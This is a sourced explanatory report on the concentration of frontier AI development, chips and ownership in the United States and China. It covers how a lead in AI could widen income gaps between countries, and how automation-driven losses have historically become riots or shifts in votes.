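# Concentrated AI capability: conflict over gains and risks, and influence over international standards and treaties

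## What is concentrated, and in whose hands

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. The term covers only the most capable systems at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 is ordinary now. The countries where developers build these systems, currently the United States and China, are the frontier states. Diplomats often also refer to middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that develop no frontier AI, though people disagree about which states qualify.

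Distributional conflict is conflict over who receives the gains from AI and who bears the losses and risks. The parties may agree that they should cooperate and still fight about the split. The split depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement. A country that would do fine alone can demand more. A reluctant party may join in exchange for a side payment, such as money or access to models. A deal that suits everyone today can still fail because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

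States and firms also compete to influence technical standards and treaties. A technical standard is a published specification or procedure, such as one for testing a model, that firms may ignore unless a law or contract requires it. A de facto standard is a practice that prevails because nearly everyone uses it, without approval from a standards body. A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law on those that consent to it.

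The possibility of a takeoff makes this urgent for many writers. A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very fast, usually because AI does much of the work of improving AI. Claims about how a takeoff would affect the division of gains apply only if one happens.

### Four things that can be concentrated

People who argue about whether AI is "concentrated" often have different things in mind.

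- Development: who trains the frontier models.
- Computing power: who runs the chips on which the models train and answer requests.
- Ownership: who holds the shares, and with them a claim on the profits.
- Command: who can order a firm to act, whether that is a founder, a board or a government.

A model's development, hardware and profits can be split among different companies and countries, as they are at Anthropic. The American firm develops its Claude models in the United States but rents almost all of its chips, mainly from Google and Amazon. Its investors in 2025 included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and a Canadian teachers' pension plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. A model built in the United States could therefore run in a data centre in Ireland and earn money for a fund in Singapore.

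Command over the firm is another separate matter. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion, its chief executive and six co-founders together owned only about 10 percent (*Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, The Korea Times, 2026). An independent five-member trust holds special shares that will eventually let it appoint most of the directors, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, from the investor site InterCapital. A government can also try to direct a firm in which it owns nothing, and the firm can resist. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Nobody publishes an index of command, though it may be the kind of concentration that matters most for a country that depends on foreign models.

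### Who builds the leading models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads with about 159 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, has about 152, and at least fourteen American models from four firms score higher. The margins of error for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap slightly, so the American lead is more certain than the ranking of any two models. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

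By another measure, the American lead is real but modest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index: in March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead on Arena, a site where people compare two answers and pick the better one. That percentage means very little, because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. The gap was 39 points, which under the usual chess formula means people would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

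### Where the chips are and who owns them

Analysts measure AI computing power in "H100-equivalents," a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip in 2023. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of all the AI computing power chipmakers have supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new supply rose from 60 to 63 percent a year in 2022–24 to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data.

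According to Epoch AI, the United States had three-quarters of the performance of GPU clusters (large installations of AI chips) in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. These older figures still circulate, but they don't measure chip supply.

Ownership of the chips is narrower than their location suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. (The 71 percent that five firms own and the 72 percent that sits in America are different sets of chips that happen to be about the same size.)

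The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, and both are large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them through foreign clouds, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reaches 2.8 million by two separate methods but claims accuracy only within an order of magnitude, so China's share can't be reliably stated to the percentage point.

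The developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggest that, as of May 2026, frontier developers did not use most of the world's AI computing power, though OpenAI and Anthropic may quickly take a larger share. Google rents chips to Anthropic, holds shares in it and competes with it, so a count of "independent" frontier developers somewhat overstates how many separate centres of power there are.

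Any of these shares could change quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the chips sold over the next two years will have more computing power than all those now installed.

### Spending and revenue

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that the largest American technology firms would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of American GDP. According to Heffernan, by October Goldman Sachs was projecting $764 billion in spending by the five big American cloud and platform firms, against $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These forecasts differ somewhat in what they count, and the ratio of American to Chinese spending, about seven to one, is more useful than either total.

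Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. For the first nine months of 2026 it reported $33.2 billion, including $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. American securities rules generally require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the quarters since then, so the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited, which makes them harder to compare with the annual ones. Growth was still very fast in 2026 but slowed, from about 145 percent between the first and second quarters to 47 percent between the second and third.

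OpenAI is still a private company and publishes no accounts. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. This unaudited figure is the current rate of revenue, calculated by adding active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

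In September the press had reported a higher figure for OpenAI, about $70 billion. The difference seems to be mostly due to accounting. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. If so, the two firms had roughly equal revenue in the third quarter, since four times Anthropic's revenue for that quarter is $68 billion. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what these two do.

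There is little profit to share yet. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. For now, the value of its owners' stakes rests mostly on profits that investors expect in the future.

### The four-month lag

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the main evidence against lasting concentration. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For example, Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 lagged by at least five months.

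Four months is probably a low estimate of the gap. Epoch's figure was three months in October 2025, and for cyber capabilities it now finds six to seven. *How far behind are open models* compares private and public tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, as one would expect if developers tune their models to public tests. The newsletter Interconnects adds that the usual measurements run models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools their developers train them to use.

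Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly sixteen times the computing power for training. According to Heffernan's summary, the Institute for Progress calculates that this advantage should give a lead of about thirteen months, and that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) closes about half of that gap. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. But if the calculation is roughly right, the short lag depends on leading firms continuing to sell access to their best models, because followers could not distill a model kept in-house.

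Open weights also spread some kinds of power but not others. A hospital in Brazil that downloads Kimi gains a model that no foreign firm can switch off, though it still needs chips to run it. And because the strongest open-weight models come from China, they do little to extend frontier AI development beyond the United States and China.

### When a few months would matter

At the present pace of progress, a four-month lag puts the follower at little disadvantage. Most companies take longer than that to change how they work, and a customer who waits gets the same capability, often for less money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". That is true only if a lead of some months brings a lasting advantage.

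In a takeoff, a lead of a few months might grow much larger. If AI makes the leader's research ten times faster while a follower four months behind continues at the old speed, then after four months the leader will have made forty months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower four. The gap between them will have grown from four months' worth of progress to forty, a little more than the progress from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-5.5 Pro.

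If the follower also gets the speed-up, by copying the leader's methods or downloading a model nearly as good, the gap stops growing at forty months' worth of progress. If it doesn't, the gap widens by another nine months' worth every month. Copying the model may not be enough, because a follower with a sixteenth of the chips can run far fewer AI researchers at once. In that case, concentrated computing power would hold the follower back even if AI development had spread.

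### Whether a takeoff has begun

Part of the scenario is already visible. Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That is the company's own count, and writing code is only one part of research. The company's headcount grew by about 170 percent over the year to September, so Claude has not ended the need for staff.

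*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful answer so far to the separate question of whether AI research is now self-reinforcing. It models AI progress as a set of loops in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by one percent, and whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. As an invented example, if a one percent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.6 percent, and one percent more research output improves AI by 0.8 percent, the product is 0.48 and each round of improvement is about half the size of the last. If the product were above one in this simple case, each round would be larger than the one before.

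In a self-described back-of-the-envelope calculation using existing data, the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. This is reason to doubt that a takeoff has started, but weak evidence about whether one will.

It is still conjecture that the loops will pass the threshold, that the leader would keep the speed-up to itself, and that faster AI research would produce things people want to buy. On the last point, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, because AI systems might get much better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most economically valuable work. If that happened, there would at first be little new income to divide.

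## How a lead in AI becomes a gap in income between countries

If faster AI research does produce things people want to buy, modest differences in growth between countries will soon become large differences in income. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other, which leads in AI, grows by 8 percent. After ten years the leader's income is about 1.6 times the follower's (1.08¹⁰ divided by 1.03¹⁰). If the leader grows by 15 percent a year, the ratio is about 3.0.

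Nobody gets poorer in this example, and the follower's income rises by 34 percent. But the follower now has far less than the leader to spend on chips, weapons, scientists and anything else the two compete for.

A lead in AI could open an income gap between countries in four ways. Firms in the leading country may adopt AI sooner. Profits and taxes may flow to that country from abroad. Machines may replace the cheap labour that poorer countries sell. The leading country may also invest its gains in more computing power, which would extend its lead.

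### Early adoption

A firm that uses AI well produces more with the same staff, so countries where many firms adopt it early should grow faster, at least for a while. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (2025) estimate by how much. They rate each country on how much of its work AI could affect, how prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get the data and technology, then feed these ratings into a model of the world economy. They find that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

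A lead in AI widens income gaps between countries partly because their people do different work, and software can speed up a bank more than a cassava farm. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on 56 economies and 16 industries, reaches a similar conclusion for the short run. It uses American data to measure how exposed each industry is to AI, which may be misleading for countries where shops or clinics work very differently from American ones.

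For now, AI use mostly tracks a country's income and its share of office jobs. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore used its Claude models 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and Canadians 2.9 times. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), countries whose work is more exposed to AI adopt more of it, but exposure adds almost nothing to predictions of adoption after accounting for income per head and the share of white-collar jobs. The correlation between income and AI use doesn't show that AI has yet made rich countries richer.

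Poor countries have on average been catching up with rich ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*. AI could therefore slow the catching-up for years before the income gap widened.

### Profits, taxes and the bill for foreign AI

When a Brazilian retailer pays to use an American model, it keeps whatever the model adds to its business, and the fee goes abroad. Part of the fee covers chips and electricity. Any profit belongs to the seller's shareholders and is taxed mostly in the countries where the seller reports it. Countries whose funds own shares in AI firms, such as Singapore, get some of this money back.

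Suppose the follower in the example spends 5 percent of its output on AI services from the leader. After ten years the income ratio is about 1.7 instead of 1.6, or 3.2 instead of 3.0 if the leader grows by 15 percent a year. The payments affect the ratio much less than the difference in growth does.

The follower's payments also buy AI services that can raise its growth. If the services raise growth from 3 percent a year to about 3.5, then by the tenth year the follower's income after paying for them is as high as if it had bought nothing. At 4 percent growth, it ends up nearly 5 percent richer than without them, and slightly closer to the leader. A country that refused to buy foreign AI to save money could easily end up poorer.

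Payments to the leading AI companies are still small relative to the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly $140 billion a year at their recent pace, a little more than 0.1 percent of world output. Payments would grow if AI replaced workers instead of helping them. If wages make up half of a country's income, and foreign AI took over a tenth of paid work at the same cost, the country would send 5 percent of its income abroad.

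If AI from a company in San Francisco replaced call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippine government would lose revenue too, because it can tax those workers far more easily than the company. The Center for Global Development post warns that public revenue will fall as labour's share of output shrinks, unless governments find new ways to tax capital.

### When low wages stop being an advantage

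Many countries grew richer by exporting goods and services produced by low-paid workers. Workers in Bangladesh sew clothes, and workers in India and the Philippines answer calls and write software for foreign firms. The same post cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60 percent of garment jobs in Bangladesh by 2030. That is an upper estimate of what machines might do, and factories may decide the machines aren't worth buying.

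The best-known formal treatment is an IMF paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*. They model two regions that differ only in overall productivity. Income per head is 15 times higher in the rich region than in the poor one, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Both regions use "robots", which here means AI and automation in general, and robots earn 4 percent of the rich region's income. They then double the productivity of robots in both regions and calculate the effects.

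How much each region gains from robots depends on how readily firms replace workers with robots when their relative costs change, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, both regions gain equally. If it is higher, the high-wage region uses disproportionately many robots, because each one replaces an expensive worker. In the model, the ratio of robots per worker between the two regions equals their wage ratio raised to the power of the elasticity. So if wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker at an elasticity of 1, and a thousand times as many at an elasticity of 3.

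At an elasticity of 3, the doubling eventually raises income per head in the rich region by 39 percent, or by 23 percent if robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor region gains much less. Alonso and colleagues do not rigorously estimate the elasticity, but data on industrial robots roughly suggest a value between 1.5 and 3.

Output in the poor region can fall for a time because robots earn such high returns in the rich region that savers in the poor one send their money there, which leaves less to invest at home. These savers later receive income on their foreign assets, so in the long run the poor region consumes more than it produces. If its government stops money from leaving, the region avoids most of the fall in output but gives up nearly all of that later income.

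The loss can become permanent through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. In an extended version of the model, the poor region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. Robots make those goods cheaper everywhere, so the region can buy fewer imports with its exports, and at high elasticities its output ends up lower than before.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when technology saves labour and natural resources, demand falls for what many developing countries sell, and that winner-takes-all markets send the profits to rich countries. They fear this could reverse the gains poorer countries made by joining the world economy over the past half-century.

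AI also threatens the usual development strategy. A government that hopes to start with cheap garments and move up to electronics, as several East Asian countries did, needs foreign buyers for the garments. If machines in the United States can sew them for less, the country loses jobs, foreign currency, and the factory experience that would have prepared it to make electronics. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for new policies in developing countries and changes to the rules of the world economy.

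All of this assumes that machines mainly replace unskilled workers. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers, the terms-of-trade effect would run the other way. Today's models are much better at writing, coding and analysis than at sewing, so the 2020 result fits a future with cheap, capable robots better than it fits the AI of 2026. With today's AI, a country's shirt exports might buy more foreign software than before, while a country that exports software services might lose badly.

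### When the leader reinvests its gains

In the IMF model, robots improve once and then stop. A lead in AI could instead reinforce itself if income from AI pays for more chips, more chips allow wider use, and wider use helps improve the AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this process for two competing economies. The model assumes that AI can do any work a human can, so its results apply only if AI reaches that level.

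The model follows three gaps between leader and follower:

- The technology gap, or how good each side's AI is. It tends to fade as knowledge spreads, but wider use by the leader increases it, because developers learn from running their systems.
- The deployment gap, or how much work AI does in each economy. It also tends to fade, but better technology increases it. Deployment can't run far ahead of the available hardware.
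- The hardware gap. It fades as the follower builds data centres, but the leader's higher income pays for more of its own.

The leader begins with a temporary advantage in all three. What happens afterwards depends on whether the gaps reinforce each other faster than they fade. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

learning × uptake > fading of the technology gap × fading of the deployment gap.

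"Learning" measures how strongly deployment improves technology, and "uptake" measures how strongly better technology increases deployment. With learning of 0.3, a 10 percent lead in deployment adds about 3 percent a year to the lead in technology. Suppose each gap would fade at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If learning and uptake are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though technology still spreads steadily to the follower.

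If hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

learning × reinvestment > fading of the technology gap × (fading of the hardware gap − reinvestment).

Sytsma scales reinvestment so that a value of 0.05 corresponds to spending about 5 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. In one of his illustrative scenarios, both gaps fade at 0.15 a year, learning is 0.2 and reinvestment is 0.05. The left-hand side is then 0.010 and the right-hand side 0.015, so the lead closes very slowly. If reinvestment doubles, the left-hand side rises to 0.020, the right-hand side falls to 0.0075, and the lead grows. With the other values unchanged, the lead starts to grow when reinvestment passes about 6 percent of GDP. The largest American technology firms are spending about 2 percent of American GDP on computing clusters. Because the other values are invented, 6 percent is not an estimate of a real threshold,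 but the example shows why the pace of reinvestment matters.

The lead also grows if better AI speeds up AI research, so that the technology gap widens by itself rather than fading. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. It corresponds to a takeoff whose benefits stay largely with the leader.

### How likely is a runaway lead?

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the lead eventually closed. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year. In the rest, the lead tended to grow slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower.

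These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for the technology gap's own rate of change. That range runs from −0.30 to +0.50, and the lead always grows when the draw is above zero, which happens in 62.5 percent of draws. In the remaining draws, where technology tends to spread, the lead closed a little more than half of the time. Only 82 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps arose without an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts that a leader could keep an accelerating lead to itself should therefore expect convergence far more often than the headline result suggests.

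The top of that range depends on guesses that half of the progress in AI software improves technology across the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The ranges for learning and uptake are 0 to 1 because there is no historical evidence for either.

A longer head start has little effect on whether the lead closes, but it widens the gap if the lead keeps growing. When money moves quickly to where it earns most, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 percent of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62 percent.

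Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits to act until the leader is five times richer. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware supply prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of the cases with one. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to impose such measures.

The model leaves out trade in goods and services between the two economies. The follower never rents the leader's AI or buys the cheaper goods made with it, so it misses the gains that made the 5 percent bill worth paying in the earlier example. The model also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens, though a country far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, the lead would become very large but would not grow without limit. The model further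 assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances and the division of income within each economy.

### The case for diffusion

Diffusion, the spread of a technology beyond the people who invented it, is the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI will produce a lasting gap in income. Open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones limit what the leading companies can charge. If OpenAI charged a bank in Nairobi ten times what it costs to run a free model that is nearly as good, the bank would switch to the free model.

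When competition pushes prices down, most of the benefit of a new technology goes to its users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. That is an average across the economy, and a firm with few rivals can keep much more. Still, if AI resembles earlier technologies, a country's gains from it will depend much more on how well its people use it than on who owns the companies that develop it.

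A country's lead in developing AI does not closely match how widely its people use it. *AI's Economic Winners*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites Microsoft's estimates of the share of people in each country who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, although the best-known frontier models come from elsewhere.

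The UAE and Singapore are rich, however, and their governments have spent heavily on digital infrastructure and training, so a low-income country can infer very little about its own chances from their success. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), adoption has risen considerably in poorer countries, but the gap between the Global North and South is still widening.

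People who are offline can't use a free model. According to the Center for Global Development, only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, against 93 percent in high-income ones, and a fixed broadband connection in low-income countries costs 31 percent of average monthly income per head. (The data are from around 2023, so access has probably improved somewhat.) Skills are also scarce. Fewer than one in five rural residents of Asia and the Pacific can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, according to *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a United Nations Development Programme article on its report of the same name.

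It is also too early to say that AI adoption decides which countries grow. A European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, which CFR cites, found that only 7 percent used AI significantly. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show in American productivity. AI has so far produced too little growth for economists to compare heavy and light users. The claim that adoption matters more than invention rests mostly on the history of other technologies.

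At the present pace of progress, the case for expecting AI to spread from the leader to other countries is fairly strong, at least for countries with reliable electricity and internet access. It would be weaker in a takeoff, a period of much faster progress, because the leader might keep its best models to itself.

### What optimists and pessimists assume

Much of the disagreement is about how much AI will add to output. CFR quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, or nearly 20 percent over a decade. The World Trade Organization falls in between, projecting that AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, according to Entrepreneur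 India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025).

These estimates measure somewhat different things, but they put limits on the likely gap. Even if rich countries got all of the gain, their incomes would rise relative to those of poor countries by less than 1 percent over a decade on Acemoglu's figure and by about 20 percent on Anthropic's. A growth advantage of 5 percentage points, let alone 12, would produce a much larger gap than either. Anyone who expects incomes in leading countries to triple relative to others within ten years is assuming a takeoff.

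Pessimists also tend to assume that AI will replace the kind of labour poor countries sell, that a few firms will be able to keep prices high, and that better AI will mostly speed up its owner's research. Optimists assume that AI will help workers more than it replaces them and that competition will keep it cheap. A person can reasonably hold some of these views without the others. For example, competition might make AI nearly free, but call centres in Manila could still go out of business because of it.

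The optimistic case for poor countries also depends on what their governments do. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building giant models, but that they must adapt the tools they import to local languages and institutions. According to the World Bank, AI could let these countries do in ten years what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly to improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions.

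UNDP's article compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, before which there was almost no income gap between regions, and warns of a new divergence unless governments intervene. It makes no growth forecast. Its list of what poor countries lack is much the same as the World Bank's, and the two organisations disagree less about what AI can do than the titles of their publications suggest. The open question is whether the governments concerned can pay for what is missing.

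## How economic losses turn into political conflict within countries

A country can gain a great deal from AI while many of its people lose. Suppose AI halves the fees of a translator in Leipzig. Her loss will affect German policy only if several things happen in turn:

1. Loss: her income or status falls, and she notices.
2. Blame: she holds someone responsible whom she can oppose, such as a company, a party or a group of foreigners.
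3. Organisation: she joins others who blame the same party, in a union, a campaign, a riot or just a bloc of votes.
4. Response: the government gives way, pays compensation, offers something else or sends in the police.

### Where most losses stop

Many economic losses never turn into political conflict because the people affected find other work. In the twentieth century, machines replaced American telephone operators, railroad telegraphers and longshoremen. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, point out that most workers could move to better-paid jobs because manufacturing was growing and people were getting more education. British workers in the Industrial Revolution did not have these opportunities. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 14 percent, while working hours grew by 20 percent. Workers rioted against machines several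 times in those years.

People who lose out may also blame the wrong cause. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. *Misattributed blame* argues that grievances against globalisation have economic origins, but that the losers often misjudge the cause and ask for policies that do little for them. If the translator decides that cheaper translators in Romania took her clients, she may vote for a party that promises to keep Romanians out, which will not raise her fees.

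Automation can also make it harder for workers to organise. In a discussion paper covering 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, Anelli and his co-authors find that union membership fell in regions more exposed to industrial robots, mostly because jobs moved from heavily unionised industries to less unionised ones. In another paper, they find that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics, so they may well not take part in it.

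Governments can ignore even a popular demand if few people base their vote on it or organise around it. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 85 percent of Americans favoured limiting machines to hazardous jobs, but Congress passed no such law.

### The threshing machine riots

The best evidence that a new machine can cause unrest comes from rural England. Farm labourers there earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from the husk with a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven machine the work of ten. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and more than 3,000 followed across 45 counties. Rioters burned farms, looted, and attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year.

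*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

That comparison alone can't show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, and other local troubles may have been associated with both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore use heavy clay soil as an instrument, meaning a variable that affected how many machines a parish had but presumably had no other effect on riots. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines because early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers mostly avoided growing on clay.

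Parishes that were entirely clay had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and about 0.21 fewer riots than parishes with no clay. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives roughly 6.5 riots for each extra machine.

This estimate is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably inflated because the advertisements missed most machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertisements that mentioned one. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. That is still large, but the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

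The soil might also have affected riots in some other way. Labourers in wheat parishes probably depended more on winter threshing, so the poor harvest before the riots may have hurt them more even where nobody had bought a machine. Caprettini and Voth partly address this by showing that soil had no clear link to unrest before the machines spread, and that it was unrelated to poor relief and population density. But 1830 was an unusual year, so earlier years can't fully show what would have happened in it without the machines.

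The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer could more easily find a factory job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These are simple correlations, since the soil method is too weak in the smaller samples, but they fit the idea that people riot less when they have other ways to make a living.

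The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The labourers could not vote, and most still couldn't after the Reform Act of 1832. An early draft of *Rage Against the Machines* claimed that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. If so, the rioters got part of what they wanted despite the sentences. This claim is not in the abstract of the published article, so it deserves less weight than the rest.

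Caprettini and Voth give reasons why later automation has caused less unrest. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines quickly eliminated that income without creating new skilled jobs. More recent technologies have mostly replaced smaller groups over longer periods. AI would resemble the threshing machine if it eliminated the main source of income for many people in the same places within a few years, which is much more likely in a takeoff than at the present pace.

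### Robots and votes

People who can vote have an easier way to protest. Frey and colleagues examine whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 American presidential election. They estimate each area's exposure to robots from the industries its people worked in and the national growth of robots in those industries between 2011 and 2015. They compare this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the vote from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

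Counties at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to Trump by about 1.3 percentage points more than counties at the 25th percentile. But more exposed counties also differ in education, race and competition from Chinese imports. Adjusting for these differences and comparing only counties in the same state reduces the gap to about 0.4 points.

Frey and colleagues also use two instruments. The first replaces each area's recent mix of industries with its 1980 mix, and the difference becomes about 0.9 points. But places that made cars in 1980 differ from other places in many ways besides robots, and a long local decline could have shifted votes by itself. The second uses robot adoption in Europe, but with all the adjustments, its margin of error is so wide that the estimate is almost no use.

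The paper's most quoted result is that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if robot exposure had barely grown. This result depends on the estimate of 0.9 points, and even then Clinton carries Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote. If the effect is scaled down to match the estimate of 0.4 points, only Michigan flips, and Trump still wins with 290 electoral votes. Robots probably moved some votes, but the evidence that they decided the election is weak.

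County figures also can't show who changed their vote. They might have been workers who lost jobs to robots, or neighbours who feared losing theirs.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, study voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimate which jobs a person with the same characteristics would probably have held before robots spread, and combine this with how easily machines can do those jobs and how fast the country adopted robots.

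By this measure, support for the radical right is 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three authors work. That is a large difference, since average support in the sample was about 5 percent. Anelli and colleagues find that exposure also raises support for the radical left, but by much less.

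This design is better than a comparison of counties, but it is not an experiment. People with less education might favour the radical right for reasons that have nothing to do with robots. The result survives adjustment for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status, which makes this explanation less likely. (If robots themselves make people more hostile to immigrants, the adjustment hides part of the effect.)

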